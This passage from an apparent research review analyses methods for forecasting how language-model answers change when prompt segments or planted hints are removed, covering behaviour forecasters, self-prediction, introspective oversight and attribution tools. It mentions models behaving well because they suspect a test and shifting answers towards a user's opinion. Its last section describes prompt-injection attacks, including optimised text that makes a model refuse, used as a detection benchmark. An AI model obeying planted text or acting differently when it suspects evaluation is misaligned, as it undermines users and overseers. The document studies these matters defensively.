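| RuleTaker | 0.668 | 0.649 | 0.601 | −0.008 |
| TreeCut | 0.840 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.258 |

On RuleTaker, the forecaster and Claude Opus 4.6 have almost the same ordinary correlation, 0.967 and 0.961. The training helped most on FEVEROUS, where the forecaster's ordinary correlation is 0.775, compared with 0.674 for GPT-5.4 and 0.578 for Claude Opus 4.6. FEVEROUS is the only one of the three datasets with evidence from real documents.

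### How much the reasoning trace contributes

Levy and colleagues conclude that a trace contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. To find out what the forecaster relies on, they trained versions of it that received less text or started from different weights.

| Version of the forecaster | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, trace, answer, prompt again | 0.723 | 0.925 |
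| Prompt, answer, prompt again | 0.714 | 0.909 |
| Prompt, trace, answer | 0.578 | 0.620 |
| Prompt only | 0.567 | 0.602 |
| Random starting weights | 0.534 | 0.553 |
| OLMo's weights kept fixed, only the head trained | 0.245 | 0.251 |

The full version scores 0.723 here instead of 0.731 because these runs used the smaller training set and a different rule for choosing the final version.

Removing the reasoning tokens lowers the rank correlation only from 0.723 to 0.714 when the task is to forecast the effect of removing parts of the prompt. When the task is to forecast how often the model would repeat its answer to an unchanged prompt, the correlation falls from 0.568 to 0.316. The paper says that removing the tokens hurts substantially on both tasks, but this is true only of the second.

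A difference of 0.009 could easily be chance, since Levy and colleagues trained each version once. The third and fourth rows suggest how large chance differences can be. The third version has no second copy of the prompt, so its scores presumably come from the first copy, where the tokens carry no information from the trace or the answer. It would then have effectively the same information as the prompt-only version, yet the two scores differ by 0.011.

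The forecaster also scored higher without the trace (0.714) than either untrained reader did with it (0.690 and 0.672). So its advantage in predicting removals can't come mainly from understanding the trace better. The results for repeated answers are much better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

Still, the trace may contribute more than 0.009 suggests. The "answer" in these experiments is all the text after the trace, and the software that extracts the final verdict allows that text to include whole sentences. If the reasoning model explains its solution there, the version without the trace still receives a summary of the reasoning. Removing the trace also lowered the ordinary correlation from 0.925 to 0.909, which raises the unexplained variance from about 14% to 17%.

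Repeating the prompt seems to matter far more than including the trace, but the table doesn't separate the benefit of the second copy from that of the answer. In the burger problem from TreeCut, if the question comes last, the model first processes the line about the price of eggs before it reaches the question about the sandwich, so it can't determine whether the line matters. It can when it processes the line again in a second copy. Testing a version that receives the prompt twice, with nothing in between, would show how well a forecaster can do from the prompt alone. The score of 0.567 probably understates this.

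### What else the forecaster could be using

The model's original answer can be a strong indicator of whether a deletion will change it. If the model answers "unknown" to a TreeCut problem, it will probably still do so with one premise fewer. A verdict of "not enough information" on a FEVEROUS claim will usually stay the same if a bullet point is removed. In a logic problem that treats every unprovable statement as false, the answer "false" often means that there was no proof that a deletion could break. A forecaster can therefore lower its scores for every segment of such prompts without identifying which segments matter.

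The version with random starting weights suggests that simple patterns account for much of the forecasting performance. This network had no exposure to English before it was trained on fewer than 5,000 prompts, yet it reached 0.534, not far below the 0.567 of the pretrained version that received only the prompt. It might have learned to recognise the dataset, the position of a segment, typical wordings, or names that appear in both the segment and the question. Such patterns are probably easy to learn in RuleTaker and TreeCut, because computer programs generated their problems from templates.

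The forecaster may also have learned to recognise prompts with unstable answers, where noise raises the labels of irrelevant segments. The readers were at a disadvantage here because they had never seen how often OLMo changes its answer on similar problems.

### Combining segments from different prompts

These clues help because Levy and colleagues pooled the segments of all test prompts before calculating the correlation, so a forecaster can score well by identifying which *prompts* are sensitive.

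The table compares three imaginary forecasters on two four-line prompts. The model answers "unknown" to the first prompt, where deletions have little effect, and gives a price for the second, where they have large effects.

| Line | Real effect | Same score for the whole prompt | Lines in reverse order | Lines in the right order, at the wrong level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, line 1 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
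| Prompt 1, line 2 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt 1, line 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Prompt 1, line 4 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Prompt 2, line 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Prompt 2, line 2 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Prompt 2, line 3 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Prompt 2, line 4 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| **Rank correlation within each prompt** | | Undefined | −1 | 1 |
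| **Rank correlation over all eight lines** | | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The forecaster that can't distinguish between lines gets by far the best overall score. The one that ranks the lines of each prompt perfectly gets the worst, just below the one that ranks them backwards. Yet the perfect ranker would be the most useful to an operator who wants to know which line of a prompt the answer depends on.

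This has happened with real data in machine translation, where researchers judge automatic scoring methods by how well they agree with human ratings. In *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation*, Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) trained a scorer that received only the original sentence, not the translation it was supposed to rate, so it could learn which sentences are hard to translate but not whether a given translation was good. On Chinese-to-English translations from a 2023 competition, it ranked fourth when they pooled all the translations, ahead of several established methods, but last when they compared only translations of the same sentence.

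Pooling also put a method that wasn't trained on human ratings at a disadvantage. GEMBA-MQM, which asks GPT-4 to judge translations, ranked seventh in the pooled comparison but tied for first within sentences. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 was less likely to exploit accidental patterns in the ratings because it hadn't been trained on them. Levy and colleagues compare a trained forecaster with untrained readers, so pooling may favour their forecaster too.

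Their results by dataset show that differences between datasets account for some of the forecaster's pooled score, but not for its lead over the readers. The forecaster's correlation is 0.73 when the three datasets are pooled, compared with an average of 0.68 when each dataset is scored separately and weighted by its number of segments. Pooling raises the readers' scores by about as much, from 0.65 to 0.69 for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 0.62 to 0.67 for GPT-5.4. Differences between prompts within the same dataset could still explain some of the forecaster's lead.

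Correlations within each prompt would settle this. Another check is to test a forecaster that must give every segment of a prompt the same score. *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* (2025) uses deliberately limited scorers from translation research in this way, since a sound measure should rank them low.

### Forecasts for new kinds of prompt

To test how well the forecaster transfers, Levy and colleagues trained it on two datasets and tested it on the third. They then trained it further on the third and tested it again. The last column shows the results of the better untrained reader from the main comparison.

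| Dataset left out | Before further training | After further training | Better untrained reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.621 |
| RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.649 |
| TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.804 |

Before the further training, the forecaster did worse on every dataset than both untrained readers, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Someone who has a new kind of prompt and hasn't measured the effect of removing any parts of it would therefore do better to use one of those two models.

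The further training was brief, at most about 600 steps, but it used the new dataset's whole training set of roughly 1,500 to 1,900 prompts, so it saved none of the reruns needed for labels. The results also don't show that training on the other two datasets helped, because there was no comparison with a forecaster trained only on the new one. The final scores are about the same as those of the forecaster trained on all three datasets together (0.660, 0.668 and 0.840).

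Transfer worked better between similar prompts. A forecaster trained on three of the four FEVEROUS subsets scored 0.565 on the fourth, which consists of claims about numbers, without further training. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.463 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.322. The subsets differ in topic and reasoning but share a prompt layout and the same three possible verdicts.

The obvious segment boundaries in these datasets also make the task easier. Someone would first have to divide a long email or contract into segments, and averaging scores over a long passage could hide a decisive phrase. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown the method works on tasks very different from those in training, and that testing this would require many more runs of the target model.

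### From deleted evidence to hints

Levy and colleagues also adapted the forecaster to predict the effect of removing a hint that suggested a verdict on a FEVEROUS claim. They tested it on 610 transcripts based on 122 claims, using two strongly worded types of hint that were absent from training.

| Method | Rank correlation | Ordinary correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster trained on removals, then on hints | 0.800 | 0.817 |
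| Forecaster trained only on hints | 0.732 | 0.814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.768 | 0.779 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.668 | 0.680 |

Training the forecaster on removals first improved the rank correlation but barely changed the ordinary correlation. Without this step, the forecaster ranked the transcripts less accurately than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Its lead of 0.032 over Claude Opus 4.6 has no uncertainty interval, and because each claim supplied five transcripts, the 610 transcripts are less informative than 610 independent ones would be.

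A forecaster could do well on this test without detecting the hint's influence. If the evidence clearly supports a claim but the model's verdict is "refutes", the model would probably have answered differently without the hint. For many of the transcripts, the forecaster may only need to work out the correct verdict and compare it with the model's answer.

### Whether the forecaster has to be a copy of the target

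Levy and colleagues report that a forecaster performs well only if it starts from the target model's weights. But they compared those weights only with random ones, so the benefit could come from the knowledge of language that any pretrained model has. To show that the target's own weights matter, they would have to train a forecaster that starts from a different language model of similar size.

In a related task, Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 23,944 examples to predict whether particular edits to a prompt would change the behaviour of Qwen3-8B. They also trained Qwen3-8B on the same examples to predict its own behaviour, then repeated the experiment with the roles reversed. On new examples, the outside model did as well as the target in both cases, and all four trained models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the task. The target models had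 their reasoning turned off and the predictions were yes-or-no, so the result may not hold for predicting the size of an effect when a model reasons at length. But it suggests that researchers could train whichever language model is most convenient as the forecaster, which would be especially useful when the target's weights are secret.

*Context-Answer Metamodels* (He and Jiralerspong, 2026) presents a newer method that also transfers between models, but it forecasts internal activations. The forecaster is trained on 500,000 prompts to predict a model's average activations while it writes an answer, using only activations from processing the prompt. One version predicts how much those averages will vary between runs. The forecaster was only slightly less accurate at predicting the averages for Qwen3.5-9B or Gemma-4-12B when it used activations from an older model, Qwen2.5-7B, instead of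 the target's own.

In principle, this could estimate the effect of removing a segment. Qwen2.5 would process the prompt with and without the segment, and the experimenter would compare the two forecasts without running the target model. He and Jiralerspong didn't test this, and an average over a whole answer might barely change if a ferry's departure time in that answer changed from 9:00 to 10:00.

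## Training a model to predict its own changes of answer

Researchers can train the target model to answer questions about itself instead of training a separate forecaster. They show it a prompt, name one part, and ask whether its answer would change without that part and, if so, to what. Levy and colleagues' Behavior Forecaster is similar because it starts as a copy of the target, but it produces scores rather than replies in words.

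Without training, models are bad at predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, such as whether they gave in when a user pushed back, and asked each model to predict how often it would show each behaviour. The predictions were just as accurate when the models were asked about capable AI agents in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own answers did. Asking a model about itself mainly made the answers more flattering.

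### Predicting the effect of a planted hint

Li and colleagues trained models to predict what happens when a hint disappears from a multiple-choice question. Their procedure was:

1. Take a question with four options from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, and add a hint towards a randomly chosen option.
2. Run the target model with and without the hint, and record its most likely answer each time.
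3. Show the predictor the question and the hint, and ask how the answer would change if the hint were removed.
4. Train the predictor to reply either that the answer would change to a particular letter or that it would remain a particular letter.

Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the hint suggests A, Sydney. The target answers A with the hint and C, Canberra, without it. The correct prediction is that removing the hint would change the answer to C. The predictor doesn't see the target's answer to the hinted question, so it has to work out both answers.

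The table shows the results on 1,395 new questions, after training on 12,642.

| Target model | Predictor | Exact match | Changed or not (F1) | Correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B | 83.4 | 87.0 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1 | 70.5 | 71.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9 | 44.4 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | 63.8 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | 56.7 | 71.3 | 67.8 |
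| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 8.1 | 33.4 | 15.5 |

An exact match requires both parts of the prediction to be right. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is averaged here over the changed and unchanged cases. A predictor that always predicted a change in Qwen's answer would score only about 40.

Li and colleagues wanted roughly equal numbers of changed and unchanged answers, so they worded the hint differently for each target model. Qwen's hint was "The answer is B", while Llama's gave B as the answer to "the previous, unrelated question". The results were only loosely balanced, as removing the hint changed 67% of Qwen's answers in the test set and 37% of Llama's.

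The untrained score of 8.9 looks too low. Li and colleagues report that untrained Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, and gave the right letter in 96.4% of the cases where the answer didn't change. Those cases make up a third of the test set, so they alone should have produced an exact-match score of at least about 23. The untrained model may have been scored on a different sample or more strictly. Training clearly helped, but perhaps by less than the table suggests.

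Because the target's answer is a single token, running the predictor takes about as much computation as deleting the hint and rerunning the target. Self-prediction would save computation only if it also worked for answers that follow long reasoning, which Li and colleagues did not test.

### The test for privileged access

Qwen might predict its own changes of answer well because it can use information about itself that other models lack (privileged access), or because it learned from the training examples how it tends to behave. Researchers separate these explanations by training another model on the same examples. If Qwen still predicts itself better than the other model does, this is evidence of privileged access.

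Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) introduced this version of the test in *Looking Inward*. They asked models to predict simple properties of replies not yet written, such as the second character or whether a number would be even, without letting the models reason first. After training, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own replies with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, a stronger model trained on the same facts about Llama, reached 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own replies with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. More examples would probably not have helped GPT-4o match Llama's accuracy on itself, because GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

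Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Within a single forward pass, the model would compute the reply it would give, then extract the property it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed with longer replies, since a model can't write a whole story in one forward pass. When they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a story's main character, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer.

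Another model that closely resembles the target should predict it almost as well as the target predicts itself. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) therefore controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are, and presents this control as an important difference from Binder and colleagues' design.

Binder and colleagues also tried a task much closer to removing part of a prompt. They trained models to predict whether a hint, or a follow-up such as "Are you sure?", would change their answers. Llama had no advantage at predicting itself. Its accuracy was 74.5%, compared with 76.5% for GPT-4o predicting Llama and 50% for guessing. Karvonen and colleagues also found no such advantage when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of edits to ordinary prompts, although Li and colleagues had found one with the same two models.

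| | Li and colleagues | Binder and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B |
| What changes | A planted hint | A planted hint or a follow-up question | Many kinds of edit to ordinary prompts |
| What to predict | Whether the answer changes, and to what | Whether the answer changes | Whether a behaviour changes |
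| Target on itself, then outsider on target | 83.4 and 58.1 for Qwen; 63.8 and 56.7 for Llama | 74.5 and 76.5 for Llama | About equal for both |

### Why the results conflict

The experiments may have measured different kinds of knowledge. In Li and colleagues' task, the letter to predict is always the target model's answer to the question without the hint. Qwen can find that letter by answering the question and ignoring the hint, whereas Llama has to predict which questions Qwen gets wrong and which wrong letters it picks.

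For Qwen, the same knowledge is almost enough to predict whether the answer changes. A random hint matches the target's original answer a quarter of the time, so a model that always followed hints would change its answer in 75% of cases. Qwen changed its answer in 67%. A predictor with access to Qwen's answers to the plain questions could therefore predict a change whenever the hint differed from Qwen's answer, and be right about nine times in ten.

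With Llama as the target, this shortcut works badly because the weaker hint changed Llama's answer only about half the time when it pointed to a different option. The predictor has to judge how easily Llama is swayed, and Llama's advantage over the outsider on the changed-or-not score shrinks to three points (74.2 against 71.3). The advantage disappears on Binder and colleagues' hint task, which also depends on how easily the model is swayed. So a model may have privileged access to the answers it would give but little or none to its own suggestibility. Giving the outsider the target's answers to the plain questions would test this explanation, and should close most of the gap if it is right.

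Karvonen and colleagues' experiment differs in two further ways. Their predictors read the target's actual response, so an outsider doesn't have to guess how the target responded to the original prompt. The responses were also free text, often long, which a model probably can't simulate in one forward pass. Karvonen and colleagues offer two other explanations. Privileged access may be a fragile effect, or, with such varied prompts, both models may need more data to learn the target's general habits before any private information can make a difference.

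The newest evidence favours privileged access, though less clearly than it first appears. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) adds an "observer" role to Qwen3.6-27B and trains the observer to answer questions about what the model did or would do. The observer shares the model's weights and can use the computation that produced the reply. Across five tests, including one of whether the model had shifted its answer towards the user's opinion, the observer's average AUROC was 0.907, compared with 0.684 and 0.647 for two larger outside models trained on the same data.

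But an outside model without this training scored 0.828 by reading the transcripts. The two trained outside models scored much lower, so the training seems to have worked poorly for them, and comparing the observer with them exaggerates the value of sharing weights. When the models could reason before judging, the observer (0.823) and the untrained GLM-5.3 (0.822) scored about the same. The researchers also acknowledge that the observer may have learned to model the assistant's behaviour from the outside, as any predictor would.

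A second stage of the observer's training includes a task that resembles predicting the effects of removals. The observer sees an edit to a prompt and reports the probability that the model would then show a certain behaviour. Its reward depends on the squared difference between this probability and the rate measured by rerunning the model, so the training rewards predicting the size of the effect as well as its direction. This stage raised the observer's average AUROC with reasoning from 0.719 to 0.823, although it also included multiple-choice questions about the model's future responses.

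### Training on causes that nobody planted

The edits in that second stage came from the CHIVE pipeline. Karvonen and colleagues had already used the same kind of data to train models to predict their own behaviour. The model responds to a prompt, then sees a claim that a specific edit would change a specific behaviour, and has to answer yes or no.

The training data contained 36,824 claims for Qwen3-8B and 40,368 for Qwen3.5-397B, half of them true. Claude Opus ran the investigations of Qwen3-8B, 28,330 of which cost about $26,000. Any improvement in Qwen3-8B might just have come from learning from a stronger model's choice of experiments, so Qwen3.5-397B investigated itself.

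The training data contained no planted hints, but both models became better at predicting whether removing a hint would change their answers. The table shows how often each model correctly predicted a change and how often it wrongly predicted one.

| Model | Kind of hint | Detected before training | False alarms before | Detected after training | False alarms after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 100% | 100% | 82% | 9% |
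| Qwen3-8B | Suggested answer to an exam question | 99% | 99% | 83% | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | User's opinion on a moral dispute | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Suggested answer to an exam question | 19% | 1% | 45% | 1% |

Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes to almost everything and the large model answered no to almost everything. After training, Qwen3-8B detected more of the influences in the moral disputes than Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts, with fewer false alarms. On the exam questions, it raised false alarms in about half of the cases without an influence, compared with a tenth for Claude Opus 4.8. The large model still answered yes too rarely and missed more influences than Claude Opus 4.8 did on both tasks. Its AUROC was better than these rates suggest, so a lower threshold for answering yes would improve its accuracy.

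The training also carried over to new investigations, including one set from the same source as the training data and another from PETRI, an automated tool that tries to provoke bad behaviour. No PETRI transcripts were used in training. On every set, both trained models came within 0.03 of Claude Opus 4.8's AUROC. The training transferred more widely than Hase and Potts found when they trained models to write more predictive reasoning traces. However, the trained models did not clearly beat an outsider that had only read the transcript, as one would expect if they had no private information to add.

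Somebody has to suspect a cause before they can ask a yes-or-no question about it. Karvonen and colleagues therefore also trained the models to give open-ended explanations of their behaviour, using the reports from the same investigations. Each report lists the causes that the experiments supported or ruled out, and the measured effect of each edit.

The results were weak. When asked why it had given an answer, the trained Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the moral disputes where the opinion had affected its answer and 82% of those where it hadn't. Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy over both kinds of hint rose from 59% to 68%, slightly above the 64% for Claude Opus 4.8.

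On new investigations, Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reading the explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. It helped weak models but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models made confident, specific claims about what would change their behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong models could already predict well from the transcript, so relying on wrong claims could reduce their accuracy more. Karvonen and colleagues also point out that an explanation of a long, messy conversation may be correct without addressing the particular edit being tested.

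### Explanations that keep up with a changing model

Training a model to describe its behaviour can change that behaviour. The labels come from reruns of the original model, so they may not match the behaviour of the trained model. Blandfort and Pawar had this problem when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models learned to predict some narrow aspects of their behaviour, but the behaviour they were predicting also changed.

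Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can match its new behaviour even when all the training labels describe its old behaviour. Suppose the original model answers C to the question about Australia's capital when there is no hint, and the training label is C. During training, the model begins to answer A instead. When asked what it would answer without the hint, it will usually say A, which contradicts the label but correctly describes its current behaviour.

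Binder and colleagues had seen an early sign of this. They trained GPT-4o to predict its own behaviour, then changed that behaviour by training it on another model's replies. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to minimise

E[−log *p*(*e* | *q*)] + λ E[KL(*p*₀(*y* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*y* | *x*))]

In the first term, *q* is a question about removing part of a prompt and *e* is the correct explanation for the original model. The second term is a regulariser that discourages the model from changing its ordinary behaviour. It measures how far the trained model's probabilities *p* for a reply *y* to a prompt *x* have moved from the original model's probabilities *p*₀, and is zero if the two are identical. λ sets the strength of the regulariser.

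The regulariser limited the drift but did not stop it. On new exam questions, the explanations matched the trained model's own behaviour 88% of the time and the original model's behaviour 78.5% of the time. The difference comes entirely from questions where the two models behave differently, and the table shows how often the explanations matched the trained model on those questions.

| Task | What the experimenters remove or change | Agreed with the trained model |
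|---|---|---|
| Exam questions | A hint | 79% |
| Verdicts on moral disputes | An instruction that frames the story in the first or third person | 82% |
| Refusals of requests | A description of the user's role | 63% |

These numbers are more impressive than they would be if the two answers were equally likely, because every training label favoured the original model. The refusal task was the hardest. Its replies were free text, and a language model had to judge whether each one was a refusal.

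The drifted model's behaviour might simply have become easier to predict. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a copy of the original Qwen on explanations of the drifted model's behaviour. The copy explained that behaviour correctly 78.5% of the time, well below the 88% the drifted model achieved when explaining itself.

In a further experiment, Guo and colleagues wrote nonsense questions about invented sciences, with made-up words as options. They trained Qwen to answer these questions while also training it to explain the effect of hints on ordinary exam questions. Its training included no explanations for nonsense questions, but it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint 90.5% of the time for the nonsense questions it was trained on and 79.8% of the time for new ones. Its answers to the new questions were close to random, so a predictor could not work them out from general knowledge.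 A version of Qwen with the same explanation training but no nonsense questions predicted these answers only at chance.

This fits Binder and colleagues' idea of self-simulation. A model that has learned to answer the question as if the hint were absent, and then report the result, will describe its current behaviour even after that behaviour changes, without training on new labels.

### When the coupling appears

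Without the regulariser, the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the trained one. During training on the exam questions, the model's behaviour matched the original's in about 54% of cases without the regulariser and about 86% with it. Guo and colleagues concluded that the labels have to stay reasonably close to what the model currently does.

They tested this by rewriting the labels at every training step so that a chosen share agreed with the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong at random. When at least 70% agreed, the explanations followed the model's own behaviour. At 60% or below, they stopped matching either the current or the original model.

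The 70% threshold depends on the details of the experiment. Guo and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher than usual, because at the normal rate the wrong labels did little harm and no threshold appeared. They also trained Qwen on labels from Llama-3.1-8B, which agreed with Qwen's own labels on only 53% of questions. The regulariser kept Qwen's behaviour close to the original model's, so its answers matched Llama's only about 55% of the time. The accuracy of Qwen's explanations fell from 88% to 69%, but they still fitted its own behaviour better than they fitted Llama's. Another model's labels are evidently less harmful than random errors, perhaps because the two models often agree for good reasons.

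Other results don't fit the explanation. Raising the learning rate made the model drift further from its labels, which should have weakened the coupling, but the coupling grew stronger. Guo and colleagues call this counter-evidence to their hypothesis.

The training method also matters. LoRA, a common method that takes little compute, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added weights. A setting called the rank determines how many are added. The explanations followed the model's own behaviour only at ranks of 96 and above, even though the model also drifted at lower ranks. Karvonen and colleagues used a rank of 64 in their main training runs, which might help explain why they found no privileged access. But the observer in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* outperformed the outsiders with a rank of only 32, so rank can't be the full explanation.

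### Swapping activations between two prompts

If a model simulates itself, the internal computation that produces its answer should also influence its explanation. Guo and colleagues looked for such a link using activation patching, which replaces some of the numbers inside a model with the corresponding numbers from another run:

1. Choose two questions with the same hint, one where removing the hint changes the model's answer and one where it doesn't.
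2. While the model processes one question, replace its activations at one layer and one token with those from the other question.
3. Measure how far this moves the model's answer towards its answer to the other question, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means a complete switch.
4. Make the same replacement while the model explains what would happen without the hint, and measure how far the explanation moves.
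5. Repeat for other layers and tokens, and calculate the correlation between the two effects.

The correlation was 0.89 for the model trained with the regulariser, so replacements that changed the answer a lot also tended to change the explanation a lot. Some correlation would be unsurprising, because both tasks begin with the same text and depend on the same important words. But it was only 0.53 for the model trained without the regulariser and 0.20 for the original Qwen, so most of the correlation developed during training, and it increased more in the model whose explanations followed its own behaviour.

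This is good evidence that the answer and the explanation came to rely on information in the same places. But both could draw separately on an earlier result, such as a representation of which option looks most plausible, so it doesn't show that the model works out its answer first and then uses it to write the explanation. Guo and colleagues use "introspection" only to mean that a model's explanations match its behaviour, and do not claim that the model is aware of its thinking.

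The 0.89 also refers to the model's answer *with* the hint. To predict the effect of a removal, the model needs its answer without the hint, and the evidence for that answer is weaker. The correlation was positive when activations from a question where the hint mattered replaced those from one where it didn't, but there was no meaningful correlation in the opposite direction. The measurement was noisier because the replaced tokens differed between the two questions, but Guo and colleagues have no explanation for the asymmetry.

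## What the predictions are used for

Anyone who can run a model can delete a sentence from the prompt and see what happens. Karvonen and colleagues raise this objection to their own work, and concede that predicting the effect of an edit is not useful in itself to someone who could test it.

To learn how removing one sentence from one prompt changes the answer, running the model twenty times works better than predicting the effect. But testing every segment of a 50-segment prompt takes 510 runs, an audit may cover thousands of prompts, and a user may be waiting for the answer. Levy and colleagues cite the human-oversight rules in the EU's AI Act as a reason why some systems may need to decide for each query whether to withhold an answer or send it to a person.

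Karvonen and colleagues defend their work differently, as a way to test tools meant for questions that editing a prompt can't answer. For example, a developer may want to know whether a model behaved well because it suspected a test, although it never wrote this down. No sentence in the prompt contains the suspicion, and an edit that made the prompt look less like a test would change other things too. Anthropic has used interpretability tools on such questions for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, but usually hedges its conclusions because there is no way to check the tools' results. Prompt edits provide questions of the same form with answers that anyone can check. If a tool fails on these, there is less reason to trust it on the others.

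This argument works better for failures than for successes. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests, the cause is always in the prompt, so a tool could do well by identifying the right sentence yet fail to detect an unwritten suspicion. They accept that the tests are useful only to the extent that the two kinds of cause overlap. They are somewhat optimistic about this overlap because many of their cases depend on how the model represents its input, such as how it interprets an ambiguous sentence.

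A deletion test also requires a suspected cause, but finding one may be the easier part. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested why a model behaved oddly. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In every case, the published cause was among the first three causes listed in at least six of ten attempts. One model had answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies, a cause that deleting parts of the prompt could not confirm.

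### When a forecaster pays for itself

Let *F* be the one-time cost of building a forecaster, *d* the cost of measuring one query directly and *f* the cost of one forecast. The forecaster pays for itself after

*F* / (*d* − *f*)

queries. All three costs can be counted in runs of the target model. The following estimate uses the size of Levy and colleagues' experiment:

- An average prompt has 58 removable segments, so ten runs of each version take 590 runs.
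- Labelling 5,628 such prompts takes about 3.32 million runs.
- Training goes through 5,347 transcripts twice. If each pass takes three times as much arithmetic as reading the transcript, training adds the equivalent of about 32,000 runs.
- A forecast counts as one run, because reading a transcript takes about as much arithmetic as writing it, although it is much faster.

The break-even point is then about 5,700 queries, almost the same as the number of labelled prompts, because labelling a prompt takes as much compute as measuring a new one and everything else takes little by comparison.

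The result depends on what the operator would otherwise do.

| Alternative to the forecaster | Runs per query | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| Ten runs of every version | 590 | 5,700 queries |
| Ten runs of each of 32 random ablations | 320 | 10,500 queries |
| An untrained reader that costs as much as 100 runs | 100 | 34,000 queries |
| One run of every version | 59 | 58,000 queries |
| Ten runs with and ten without one suspect segment | 20 | 176,000 queries |

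The figure for the untrained reader's compute is a guess. Levy and colleagues estimate that their forecaster uses less than a ten-thousandth of the readers' compute, which would put that break-even point below 340 queries.

A busy service could reach any of these break-even points quickly, but an auditor with 500 documents would do better to measure the effects of removal directly. The queries also have to resemble the training prompts, since Levy and colleagues' forecaster did worse than untrained readers on new kinds of prompt. Updating the target model may also require new labels. Using fewer labelled prompts would lower the break-even point in proportion, but Levy and colleagues didn't test how much this would reduce accuracy.

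An operator could also use the forecaster to choose three suspect segments, then test only those by rerunning the model. That would take 40 runs per prompt instead of 590, and the operator would still base the final decision on a measurement. Levy and colleagues didn't test this either.

### Checking answers and shortening prompts

Most uses that researchers have tested rely on less compute-intensive estimates of fixed-response effects. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to help Llama-3-8B check its own answers to 1,000 questions from each of two collections, HotpotQA and Natural Questions. They made 256 ablations per answer to find the sentences that most influenced it. Then they showed the model only those sentences, or for HotpotQA the short documents containing them, and asked whether the answer followed. The model's probability of saying yes distinguished right answers from wrong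 ones substantially better than it did when the model saw the whole text.

The idea is that an answer is suspect if the text that caused it doesn't support it. But the selected text was also shorter, which may have made checking easier. A comparison with equally short text chosen in another way would separate the effect of length from the effect of the selection method. The check could also wrongly reject a correct answer that the model knew from training, because the sentences with the highest scores might be unrelated to the answer.

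Cohen-Wang and colleagues also had the model answer again from the selected text alone, which improved its answers on both collections. They suggest that the model sometimes answers wrongly because it finds the right sentences but misinterprets them when irrelevant text is present. Pruning can correct those mistakes, but not mistakes where the model relied on the wrong sentences.

Improving an answer this way takes a lot of computation because it requires 32 or more ablations. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry repeated the experiment with AT2 on 4,000 HotpotQA questions, each with several passages, only two of them relevant. Keeping the passages with the highest AT2 scores improved the answers more than choosing passages with 32 ablations or average attention, and took far less computation than the ablations.

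If a prompt repeats a fact that the answer needs, pruning every segment with a low score could delete all the copies.

### Locating planted text

A prompt injection is text that an attacker hides in a document or web page to take control of a model's reply. If the attack works, the planted text should be among the strongest influences on the reply. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite ranked the planted text first.

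| Target model | Planted text | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Handwritten instructions | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Characters optimised to make the model refuse | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | An instruction inside optimised text | 91 | 98.9% | 100% |

The paper's main text gives a success rate of over 95% for both handwritten and optimised attacks. That figure is correct for all the cases pooled, most of which come from Llama-3-8B, but not for either Phi-3-mini set.

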